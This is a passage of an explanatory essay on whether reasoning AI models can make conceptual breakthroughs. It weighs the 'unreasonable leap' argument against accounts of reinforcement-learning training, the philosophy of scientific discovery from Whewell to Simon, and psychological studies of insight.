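# Can Reasoning AI Systems Make Conceptual Breakthroughs? The Argument from Unreasonable Leaps

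## What counts as a breakthrough, and how reasoning models work

A conceptual breakthrough is a discovery that changes a field's concepts, assumptions or questions, and people disagree about whether artificial intelligence can make one. Solving a problem that a field has already posed is a different achievement, and AI systems now do it often. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one go. Mathematicians had posed the question long before and knew what an answer would have to look like. Albert Einstein, by contrast, changed the concept of time in 1905 when he proposed that it runs differently for different observers. Other physicists already had the equation, but Henri Poincaré had called the time in it "fictitious", as Tom Zahavy notes in *LLMs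 can't jump* (2026). Einstein took it to be real, and so gave up Newton's single universal time.

Some philosophers, scientists and AI researchers hold that current AI systems can settle conjectures but cannot make a proposal like Einstein's. They argue that the greatest discoveries began with a leap to an idea that existing knowledge neither implied nor made probable. Language models learn statistical patterns from existing text and, in their newer forms, reason step by step. Critics conclude that these systems can reach only ideas that existing knowledge implies or makes probable, and so cannot make such a leap.

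Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the argument in nearly this form. He says large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have mastered pattern matching and are quickly mastering formal proof, but are "structurally incapable" of the leap to new premises. Ian Leslie's newsletter, The Ruffian, gave general readers a milder version, in which the models are unlikely to make scientific breakthroughs on their own. Much of the dispute is over whether such breakthroughs are impossible or only unlikely.

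### Results, methods and concepts

A "discovery" can be a new result, a new method, or a new concept or framework. A new result answers a question that the field could already ask. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed an unseen eighth planet, an example used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). Astronomers soon found Neptune, and Newton's theory of gravity did not have to change. A new method is a better way of getting answers, such as a faster algorithm. A new concept or framework changes the questions themselves. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion, presented in 1777, made chemists rethink their whole subject.

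Only new concepts and frameworks count as conceptual breakthroughs, though a new result may be harder to get and may matter more. Conceptual breakthroughs tend to be incomplete at first. Lavoisier initially thought of oxygen as a "principle of acidity", not a chemical element. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn concluded from such cases that one usually cannot say exactly when a discovery happened, or even who made it.

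In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Eamon Duede and Daniel Friedman draw a different distinction, between discoveries that bridge a known gap in knowledge and those that reveal a gap nobody had noticed. Jocelyn Bell Burnell made a discovery of the second kind in 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, when she saw a regular "scruff" in a radio telescope's readings and kept investigating what turned out to be the first known pulsar. Duede and Friedman use her case to argue that a discoverer need not have deep expertise, and that an AI system can therefore be one too. Both of their AI examples, however, start from a well-specified problem. They make a good case for crediting machines with results and methods, but leave open whether machines can also be credited with new concepts.

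The best-known attempt to draw these lines is *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. She starts from the conceptual space, a structured style of thinking that people pick up from their culture, such as a theory in chemistry, a school of painting, or the rules of the limerick. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an existing space. Boden likens it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that the driver had never noticed on the map. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think what the old style of thinking made unthinkable. Conceptual breakthroughs are mostly transformational, but Boden allows for degrees of change, and her scheme has no sharp border between a bold exploration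 and a small transformation.

She also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. This matters for testing machines, because a system might reach an old idea independently, provided its training text contained no trace of it.

Boden does not share the pessimism of the leap argument. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she held that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. Evolutionary programs were already altering their own rules at random and producing images that nobody could have predicted. In 2004, she wrote that transforming a space is "relatively easy" and that the hard part is defining a good result clearly enough for a program to do the selecting. She therefore places the difficulty in judging ideas, whereas Zahavy places it in having them.

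### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in an existing document, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of writing. To produce text, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an improbable token.

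In 2022 researchers found that language models answer simple logic and mathematics problems better when the user asks them to think step by step. The model then writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later tokens can build on earlier ones. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have further trained, using rewards, to work through long chains of thought before it answers.

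*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the usual technique its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers pick tasks whose answers a program can check, which spares people from grading the output. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes sixteen attempts. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer, and for keeping to a set format, and ignores how the reasoning got there. It then works out how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

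A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If four of the sixteen attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and that of low-scoring ones less probable, with a limit on how much each step can change the model. If all sixteen fail, they all score the same and training has no basis for favoring any of them, so this kind of reward can amplify only what the model already produces occasionally.

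The effect was still large. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which got this training without first studying worked examples of reasoning, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps. At one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" often, and one of its solutions contains the phrase "an aha moment".

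That phrase is weak evidence of anything like human insight, because a written chain may not describe the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine reports several findings to this effect. William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain. Weiyan Shi and colleagues, working on open models in 2025, found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that the models perform "approximate retrieval", in which the chain works like mumbling to jog one's memory and brings back a patchwork of reasoning from the training text. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that the models reason as a human would, and blames one well-known set of failures on a quirk of now-obsolete models. Outsiders can hardly settle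 this for the strongest systems, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains.

Developers can also get better results from a model by changing how they run it. They can ask the same question many times and take the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent. They can also use a generate-and-test system, such as the one Duede and Friedman describe for bin packing, the problem of fitting items that arrive one by one into as few boxes as possible. A language model writes a short program that scores the open boxes for each new item. A separate evaluator runs the program on a test sequence, discards it if it fails to run or overfills a box, and otherwise counts the boxes used. The system then gives some of the best programs back to the model, asks it for a better one, and repeats this about a million times. This produced a packing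 rule that nobody had considered before, which packs boxes tightly but avoids leaving small, useless gaps.

The evaluator in this loop is a verifier, meaning anything that checks a candidate idea, such as a test program, an experiment or an expert. In mathematics it may be Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, rely on Lean while they search. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's model found its unit distance proof by reasoning alone.

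### What "statistical" does and does not mean

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, describe language models as entirely stochastic, because they learn correlations from text in training and write by sampling from the result. A model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely continuation. They point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. This much is right, at least for a model trained only to predict text, and it is a reason for caution.

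A model can still give answers other than the most common one, because it assigns probabilities to sequences that nobody has ever written, and sampling sometimes picks improbable ones. Reward training also breaks the link between how often people have written an answer and how likely the model is to give it. Under DeepSeek's procedure, a wrong answer loses probability no matter how many people have written it.

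The word "statistical" also doesn't settle whether anything inside the model amounts to reasoning. It describes how the developers fitted the model's numbers, and the fitted model may carry out all sorts of procedures. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think models form an implicit picture of the world and reason within it, while others see only surface matching. They conclude that the models do no abductive reasoning, but they limit this conclusion to text-only models that work by completing tokens and set aside systems with checks supplied by other software.

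### Deduction, induction and abduction

The leap argument relies on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction derives what follows from premises. If rain always wets the lawn and it rained last night, then the lawn got wet. Induction generalises from cases. If the lawn got wet on every rainy night so far, we infer that rain wets the lawn. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. If the lawn is wet and rain would explain it, then perhaps it rained. Abduction is risky because another hypothesis, such as a sprinkler, could explain the same fact.

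Zahavy argues that machines can do induction and, increasingly, deduction, but not abduction. However, the way a model was made does not determine which inferences it can produce. A model fitted by statistics can write a valid deduction, and the proof assistant Lean can confirm that it is valid.

"Abduction" has two meanings. Peirce meant forming a hypothesis, which he called "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". Most philosophers now mean choosing the best of the available explanations. Floridi and colleagues report that models often come close to human level when they must pick the better of two explanations for a story, but this result doesn't directly test Zahavy's claim, which is about forming hypotheses.

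Peirce's schema for abduction runs as follows: we observe a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains, that A already appears in the second premise, so the idea must have occurred to the reasoner before the inference starts. The schema can therefore show that an idea deserves consideration, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from, in people or in machines.

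Frankfurt's objection concerns the distinction philosophers of science draw between discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, and justification, how anyone shows that it is right. August Kekulé is supposed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, but whether he did has no bearing on whether the structure is correct. Critics of AI disagree about which of the two the machines fail at. Floridi and colleagues say that models seem to manage only discovery, producing candidate ideas that they cannot test against the world. Zahavy thinks that models are good at working out the consequences of an idea but cannot supply the idea itself.

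### The parts of a discovery

In 1840, the philosopher of science William Whewell divided discovery into having a "happy thought", using it to bind the facts together, and verifying it. Later philosophers often speak of generating, pursuing and validating an idea. A slightly more detailed list is useful for judging machines.

1. Choosing the problem. Somebody has to see that something needs explaining, which was most of what Bell Burnell did. Before general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, Newton's theory had one known anomaly, and astronomers blamed that on an undiscovered planet.
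2. Producing the idea. Whewell thought that no rule could lead to the happy thought, and the leap argument aims at this point above all.
3. Changing the concepts. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) draws a helpful line here. Several models can override their usual answer when the constraints they receive exclude it. How a model might propose the constraints, and the range of possible answers, is a further question.
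4. Holding to the idea. New ideas often look worse than the old ones at first, and people drop good ones by mistake. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations for gravity by 1913, rejected them through an error, and Einstein needed two more years to get back.
5. Checking it. Lean can check a proof mechanically as soon as someone has written it out in full. Arthur Eddington's measurements of starlight bending near the Sun, which supported general relativity, came four years after the theory.

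## Why some philosophers held that discovery has no method

In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), Whewell wrote that "an Art of Discovery is not possible", because each step requires invention, sagacity and genius, which no art can supply. He was rejecting Francis Bacon's hope for an instrument that would let anybody construct scientific truths, as a pair of compasses lets anybody draw an exact circle. Many founders of modern science had shared Bacon's belief that discovery has a method. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton all claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths.

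The leap argument comes from the view that discovery has no method. Later philosophers and scientists repeated this view in stronger words, but they did not all mean the same thing by it, and most of their claims were too weak to support what critics of AI now argue.

### Whewell's happy guesses

Whewell, in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, thought the main step in concluding that planets move in ellipses was thinking of ellipses at all. People usually leave this step out and think of induction as adding up cases: Mercury, Venus and Mars move in ellipses, so all planets do. Whewell compared facts to pearls, which "will not hang together till some one provides the String". Astronomers already knew the planets' distances and periods as separate facts. Johannes Kepler connected them in his third law with an idea of his own, comparing the squares of the periods with the cubes of the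 distances. Whewell added that once somebody has supplied the string, other people soon forget it was ever missing.

Whewell could not say where the conceptions behind discoveries come from. Aristotle tried to explain the lever by the strange properties of the circle, while Archimedes explained it by pressure. Whewell thought it difficult or impossible to describe the habits of thought that led Archimedes to this explanation, and he called successes of this kind "happy Guesses".

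Whewell could, however, describe much of what happens around the guess. Kepler recorded his failures, and Whewell counted nineteen hypotheses about the motion of Mars that Kepler worked out before settling on the ellipse. Whewell thought other discoverers do the same thing too fast for anyone to trace, with "a perpetual creating and selecting power at work". In his history of the sciences, he wrote that trying wrong guesses is apparently the only way to hit upon right ones, which describes generate and test more than a century before anyone programmed a computer to do it.

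Whewell thought discoverers usually reach the truth through a new kind of idea, rather than by listing the obvious cases or adjusting their last failed guess. Chemists, for example, stopped rearranging the four elements and began to think of substances that neutralize each other. Kepler's ellipse was an exception, since it was much like his earlier attempts. Although Whewell ruled out an art of discovery, he recommended several methods in the same book. One is the method of residues, in which the investigator subtracts the effects of every known cause and then looks for a cause of what remains. Adams and Leverrier inferred Neptune's existence in much this way.

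### Einstein and Popper on the missing path

On 7 May 1952 Einstein drew a sketch for his old friend Maurice Solovine to clear up a misunderstanding. A horizontal line stands for E, a person's immediate experiences. A curved arrow rises from the line to A, the axioms of a theory. Straight lines run down from A to S, S′ and S″, the particular statements that a physicist deduces from the axioms, and dotted lines run from these back to E, where experience tests them. Einstein says of the curved arrow in *Letters to Solovine* that "there is no logical route leading from the E's to the A's", only an intuitive and psychological connection. Zahavy bases his case against language models on this sketch.

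Einstein's reason was that experience constrains a theory's axioms but never singles out one set. According to the Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 7*, he held that another set of principles might fit the same observations equally well. This argument concerns what evidence can prove, and leaves open how a mind, or anything else, gets from experience to axioms.

Critics who borrow the sketch tend to overlook its dotted lines. Einstein considered the connections they represent extralogical too, because no logical rule links a concept such as "dog" to a person's experiences of dogs. Image-recognition programs now routinely make that connection, so a machine can take a step that is extralogical in Einstein's sense.

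A year later Einstein told Solovine that "unless one sins against logic, one generally gets nowhere". He was defending the shortcut of basing geometry on perfectly rigid bodies, which do not strictly exist. He compared it to the scaffold that builders need for a house but that isn't part of the house.

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, held that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas" and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". He wrote this in *The Problem of Induction*, the opening of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), and quoted an earlier remark of Einstein's to the same effect. Writers who quote Popper's words often leave out that he was separating discovery from justification. For Popper, logic deals only with justification, that is, whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or allows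 a test of it. He left the question of how a tune or a theory occurs to a person to psychologists. This division gives no reason to think that psychologists will find no regularities, or that a machine could not have ideas.

Popper's view of induction also makes it awkward to cite him in support of the leap argument. He thought that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, or even makes it probable. Any principle that justified the inference would itself have to be justified by experience, which would require a further principle, and so on without end. If he is right, even an ordinary generalisation is as much a guess as relativity, so great breakthroughs are not distinctively irrational.

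### Polanyi, Kuhn and Feyerabend

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described discovery as a leap across a gap. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he wrote that a logical gap separates a problem from its solution, and that the discoverer crosses it by an illumination that no rule could have produced. The wider the gap, he thought, the greater the ingenuity. In a passage reproduced by Mars Hill Audio, Polanyi takes up a puzzle from the mathematician George Polya. A finished proof resembles an arch, in which every stone needs the others to stay up, so it is unclear how the builder can put the stones in one at a time. Polanyi answers that the unfinished proof is held up by the solver's anticipation, a feeling at each step that the gap has narrowed. He insisted that nobody can spell this capacity out. But a feeling of getting closer guides a search, so his discoverer crosses the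 gap in steps, with some sense of direction.

Polanyi also used the gap to describe the distance between scientists who work in rival frameworks and cannot prove anything to each other. Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn*, argues that Thomas Kuhn's ideas are similar enough to make Polanyi a likely source for them. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn wrote that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, methods and model problems, and that moving to a new one is a conversion experience that nobody can force. Each side argues from its own premises, so its arguments can persuade but cannot be "logically or even probabilistically compelling" to anyone who refuses those premises. Kuhn also pointed out that anomalies do not settle the matter, because defenders of the old paradigm devise adjustments to absorb them.

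Philosophers reacted with hostility to Kuhn's claim that scientists choose between paradigms without rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* traces this to a common assumption that being rational means following rules, which made the claim sound like calling science irrational. More important for the leap argument, Kuhn's conversions mostly happen to scientists deciding whether to adopt a paradigm that someone has already proposed. Kuhn did say that the new paradigm itself may come all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night, to a person deep in the crisis, but he admitted that he did not know how this happens and that it may stay inscrutable.

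Paul Feyerabend, once a follower of Popper, went furthest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* explains his slogan "anything goes" as the claim that every rule of method has only limited validity. The slogan drew on his 1962 argument that an anomaly can sometimes refute an established theory only after somebody has invented a rival. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. Botanists and physicists had watched it for decades without seeing a threat to the prevailing heat theory, in which a liquid at an even temperature cannot keep anything moving. Experimenters could use the jitter as evidence against that theory only after Einstein calculated how far the particles should drift, using the rival theory that heat is the motion of molecules.

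Feyerabend concluded that scientists should sometimes propose ideas that contradict well-confirmed theories and accepted facts, since a scientist who never does so may never find the facts that would overturn them. Such proposals go against the evidence, but he had a reason for recommending them, and his advice is a kind of rule that a programmer could write into a search.

### Galileo and the falling stone

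Feyerabend's main example in *Against Method* (1975) was an old argument that the Earth stands still. If the Earth turned, the argument went, a stone dropped from a tower would land to the west, because the tower would move east while the stone fell. At the latitude of Pisa the ground moves at about 335 metres a second, and a stone takes about three seconds to fall 45 metres, so it should land a kilometre away, but it lands at the foot of the tower.

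Galileo answered in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) that the stone shares the tower's motion before it is dropped and keeps that motion as it falls. An observer on the tower shares this motion too, so he sees only the stone's fall. Galileo compared this to a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship, which lands at the foot of the mast. His spokesman in the dialogue said he was certain of this without having tried it. Pierre Gassendi confirmed it by experiment on a galley in 1640.

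Feyerabend pointed out that even a seemingly bare observation like "the stone falls straight down" contains the assumption that the motion we see is all the motion there is. Galileo replaced this assumption and so changed what the observation meant. In Feyerabend's view, he did this partly by propaganda, persuading his readers that they had believed the new assumption all along.

In 1632 it was reasonable to believe that the Earth stood still. Nobody could feel it move or see the nearer stars shift over the year, as they should if the Earth travels round the Sun. Friedrich Bessel first measured that shift in 1838. Galileo's telescope had shown a full set of phases on Venus, which ruled out Ptolemy's system. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, implied the same phases. Galileo's favourite proof, from the tides, was wrong. A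 careful reader could have sided with Tycho or withheld judgment.

A little probability makes the stone's part in this clearer. Let q be the probability that a falling body keeps the motion it shared before it fell. If the Earth is still, the stone is certain to land at the foot of the tower. If the Earth turns, the stone lands there with probability q. So, for a reader who treats the two questions as separate:

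odds that the Earth turns, after seeing the stone = odds before × q

A reader who began with even odds should have ended at about 9 per cent with q at 0.1, and at about 47 per cent with q at 0.9. The stone can never count in favour of a turning Earth, so Galileo could only weaken it as evidence against one. He did this by raising q, using an example that anybody with a ship could check. His idea went against the evidence as most educated people understood it, and he changed how they understood it largely by ordinary argument.

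### Three meanings of "unreasonable"

In *Man and Superman* (1903), George Bernard Shaw wrote that "all progress depends on the unreasonable man", who keeps trying to adapt the world to himself instead of adapting himself to the world. The maxim is about stubbornness, a character trait that has little to do with inference.

*All Progress Depends on the Unreasonable* (Ramirez de Chanlatte, 2026) uses this idea to argue against current AI: "You cannot reason your way to a scientific revolution; you must be unreasonable." An investment firm published the essay to explain why it had backed a company called Unreasonable Labs, so this report uses it only as a clear statement of the position. On this view, today's systems find patterns and interpolate within existing data, whereas a breakthrough requires somebody to live with an anomaly without resolving it. Yet the essay's proposed remedy is a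 network of facts organised by explicit formal rules, so "unreasonable" can hardly mean free of rules.

The word has at least three meanings. An idea may be unreasonable because it is not deducible from what people know. It may be unreasonable because it runs ahead of the evidence or against it, as a moving Earth did for most readers in 1632. Or it may be unreasonable because no rule-governed process produced it. The last is a claim about where an idea came from, and it does not follow from either of the others. With the meanings marked, the leap argument runs like this:

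1. Nobody could have deduced the great conceptual breakthroughs from existing knowledge. (Not deducible)
2. Some of them also ran ahead of the evidence or against it. (Against the evidence)
3. No rule-governed process can reach an idea that existing knowledge neither implies nor makes probable. (The bridge from the first two meanings to the third)
4. So no rule-governed process produced those breakthroughs. (No rule-governed process)
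5. An AI system is a rule-governed process.
6. So no AI system can make a breakthrough of that kind.

Premise 1 is true, but it is also true of almost everything worth knowing. "All swans are white" can't be deduced from any number of observed swans, and the straight line a spreadsheet fits to scattered points can't be deduced from those points. Premise 2 holds for some cases, including Galileo's, although his work changed how the evidence looked.

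Premise 5 is ambiguous because "rule-governed" can mean two things. Whewell denied that there are precepts which a person without talent could follow to a discovery. A language model follows rules in a different sense, because its computer carries out exact arithmetic. Someone who understands that arithmetic cannot get a recipe for discovery from it, any more than a physiologist could get one from the laws governing nerve cells. If premise 3 covers everything that runs according to laws, it presumably covers brains too, and Einstein could not have found relativity. If it covers only recipes a person could write down and follow, premise 5 is false of a trained model, because nobody wrote its recipe. The conclusion therefore does not follow unless the argument's defenders can show that human minds work by something other than law-governed processes.

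### Whether the historical cases show an absence of procedure

Even without that difficulty, someone would have to show that step 4 is true of the actual cases. Galileo's case doesn't support it. In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme had already argued that an arrow shot straight up from a turning Earth would share its motion. Copernicus suggested something similar about falling bodies in 1543, and Giordano Bruno used the example of a ship in 1584. The idea can also be reached fairly mechanically, by listing every assumption the tower argument depends on, denying each in turn, and checking whether what remains is consistent. One of those assumptions is that a dropped stone loses the tower's motion. Most of the denials would produce nothing useful, but a person or a program could follow the routine.

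Relativity and quantum theory, the favourite examples of discontinuity, drew more on earlier physics than textbooks suggest. In *Arches and Scaffolds*, a historical study of five cases from the early years of the two theories, Janssen concludes that physicists built each new structure on top of an older one, as masons build a stone arch on a wooden frame. In four cases they later discarded the older structure entirely, and in the fifth they kept part of it. In 1924 and 1925, several physicists used Niels Bohr's correspondence principle, which requires quantum theory to agree with classical physics where classical physics works, to build the new quantum theory. Paul Dirac told his students in 1927 that the new theory required "very few changes" from the classical one, though he called the changes fundamental.

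On this account, Polanyi's half-built arch has a plainer support, which is the old theory. Kuhn's view was closer to Janssen's than his reputation suggests. In 1970 he described the way out of the quantum crisis as a series of connected steps, and complained that the philosopher Imre Lakatos had brought in the decisive innovation "like a magician pulling a rabbit from a hat".

Scientific discoveries look more like leaps than they were, because scientists leave out the steps that led to them. According to a friend, Carl Friedrich Gauss used to say that a good building should not show its scaffolding once complete. Whewell made the same point when he wrote that people forget the string once it holds the pearls.

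None of this proves that a procedure existed. Janssen quotes the historian Max Jammer's aim of showing that each stage of quantum mechanics depended on the ones before it "without necessarily following from them as a logical consequence". Each of fifty small steps may still need a guess. And a historian who knows where the path ended can always pick out the steps that led there and leave out the ones that didn't. So the cases support the claim that the breakthroughs were not deducible, and are at most weak evidence that a rule-governed process could have produced them.

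### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, opens *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1977, first published in 1973) by joking that Popper, unusually for an author, denies the existence of his subject less than a tenth of the way through his book. Simon had disagreed with Popper for years about whether discovery has a logic. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, credits Simon with helping to revive the study of discovery among philosophers.

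Simon's argument depends on separating two problems that Popper had treated as one. The first is whether a pattern found in existing data will hold for new data. Nobody can guarantee that, and Popper's regress fully applies to it. The second is how to find a pattern in the existing data. This involves no prediction, so the regress doesn't arise, and some search methods are clearly better than others. For Simon, a logic of discovery is a set of standards for judging these methods.

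A method of discovery can exist without guaranteeing success. Letter puzzles, which Herbert Simon studied with the psychologist Kenneth Kotovsky, are a simple illustration. In the row A B M C D M E F M G H M, a solver who looks for only two relations, "same letter" and "next letter in the alphabet", soon notices that every third letter is M and that the others run through the alphabet in order. Nothing guarantees that the next letter will be I, but the solver has found the pattern by a method anyone could state, and much faster than someone trying rules at random. Similarly, no known method guarantees a win in chess, but some methods of choosing a move are better than others.

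Premise 3 is false as it stands, since listing all strings of symbols, shortest first, is a rule-governed process that reaches every idea anyone can write down. This process is far too slow to be useful. With an alphabet of thirty symbols, there are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, strings of twenty symbols, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about ten trillion years to go through them. If experience cuts the sensible choices at each position from thirty to three, only 3²⁰ strings remain, about 3.5 billion, and the computer finishes in three and a half seconds. Simon called rules of thumb that narrow a search in this way heuristics. They can make a hopeless search easy even if none of them is certain.

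### What defenders of the leap can answer

Defenders can accept all of this but say that Simon left out the hard part. In the letter puzzle, somebody has already decided that the alphabet matters and that "same" and "next" are the relations to look for. Nobody told Archimedes that pressure mattered. Whewell made this point when he distinguished new ideas from new modifications of old ones, and it is a good one. But a new concept can often be defined in old terms. Momentum, which Whewell called a creation of the mind, is mass multiplied by velocity. A program that tried products of familiar quantities would find it early, along with thousands of products that nobody wants. So at least part of the difficulty is recognizing that a concept is worth keeping, rather than forming it.

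A second answer to Simon is that heuristics tend to exclude ideas that go against the evidence, because they come from past success and cut whatever has looked wrong before. In the toy search above, if the right string contains one symbol that experience had ruled out, the three-and-a-half-second search misses it. A search that allows one such exception takes about ten minutes, one that allows two takes about fifteen hours, and one that allows three takes over a month. On this picture, the time needed to reach an unreasonable idea rises steeply with each further step away from what looked sensible, but there is no particular point at which reaching it becomes impossible.

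The toy example also assumes that a test takes a billionth of a second. Real tests can take years, as Eddington's did, and a system that produces a million bold theories of gravity has made little progress if nobody has the time or resources to check them.

Defenders can also object that such procedures rely on hindsight, and I expect a historian would press this point. Anyone can devise a procedure for a discovery already made by choosing heuristics that lead to it. The routine given above for Galileo's stone is open to this objection. Simon's side can meet it only with procedures that were fixed before anyone knew the answer, and he and his colleagues spent much of the following years writing discovery programs. But defenders who make this objection have given up premise 3 in its original form. Instead of claiming that no process could make the leap, they now claim that nobody has yet built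 one that does, and a working machine could prove them wrong.

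## How insight comes about in people

Much of the evidence for leaps comes from discoverers' own accounts. The best known is from a lecture Henri Poincaré gave in 1908. Around 1880, he spent two weeks trying to prove that a family of functions, which he later named Fuchsian, could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and lay awake while ideas collided and locked together in pairs, and by morning he had shown that one class of these functions did exist. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion, he saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's axiom about parallel lines fails. Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, quote his remark that the idea came "without anything in my former thoughts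 seeming to have paved the way". He felt certain of it, continued his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

In his published lecture, *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré attributed the idea to unconscious work. He thought the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach awareness. In his view, conscious work was needed beforehand to set the ideas moving and afterwards to check the result. He admitted that the feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him.

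August Kekulé described his discovery in 1890, at a celebration in Berlin of his theory that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring. He said he had been dozing by the fire in Ghent when he saw chains of atoms twisting like snakes, until one seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences. Some scholars doubt the story. Other chemists had drawn ring-shaped molecules before he published his theory in 1865, Kekulé knew their papers, and one modern critic accused him of inventing the dream to claim priority. Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, is inclined to believe him, because nobody in 1890 was contesting his priority and he had no motive to lie. But Rocke concedes that Kekulé could have sincerely misremembered an evening from 28 years earlier.

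Even if the dream happened, it settled very little. Chemists of the time could draw more than 200 structures for a molecule of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, so the hard part was finding a reason to prefer one. In 1862, the likely year of the dream, they believed that benzene came in two forms, which the ring theory rules out. Over the next two years, several chemists showed that it has only one form, and that benzene with two hydrogen atoms replaced generally comes in three, as a ring predicts. Kekulé kept a draft for nearly a year. He warned a friend that "the good parts are not new, and the new parts not good" shortly before he published in January 1865.

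### How close people feel to an answer

Neither man could report anything he was not aware of at the time, so psychologists have turned to watching people solve small puzzles. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) had volunteers mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a scale from "cold" to "hot". Some of the problems were classic insight puzzles. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. A solver who thinks backwards from the last day has almost nothing to calculate. The other problems were multi-step puzzles or school algebra.

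Ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but mostly stayed low on insight puzzles until the answer came. Polanyi's idea that a solver feels the gap narrowing therefore fits algebra better than insight. The difference was moderate, however. In the larger experiment, where 39 students gave usable ratings, the correlation between problem type and the steepness of the rise was 0.35. This means that in about two out of three pairings of a solved algebra problem with a solved insight puzzle, the algebra problem had the steeper rise.

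The students were also poor judges of which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked the problems from most to least likely to be solved. Their rankings predicted their results fairly well on algebra (a correlation of 0.40) but hardly at all on insight puzzles (0.08). They expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight puzzles and solved 34 per cent. The group's success rate on each puzzle predicted an individual's results very well (0.77), so an experimenter with a table of past results could say quite accurately which puzzles a student would solve.

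Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no good criterion for an insight problem, and proposed defining it by the sudden jump in warmth. Later work makes that hard to accept. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, researchers showed people videos of magic tricks and asked how the magician did them. Participants reported insight on 29 per cent of 971 trials, and their warmth ratings were no different on those trials. People could also solve the same trick with or without insight. When a ball vanishes and reappears under a cup, some viewers might suddenly realize that there are two balls, while others could start by noticing that the magician never put the ball in his hand. Many researchers now ask people after each answer how it came to them.

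### The seconds before the answer

Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, gave volunteers three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for one word that goes with all of them ("apple"). After each solution, the volunteers pressed a button to report whether it had come with an "aha". They solved the same kind of puzzle with and without an "aha", at about the same speed, so differences in brain activity between the two could not be due to the type or difficulty of the puzzles.

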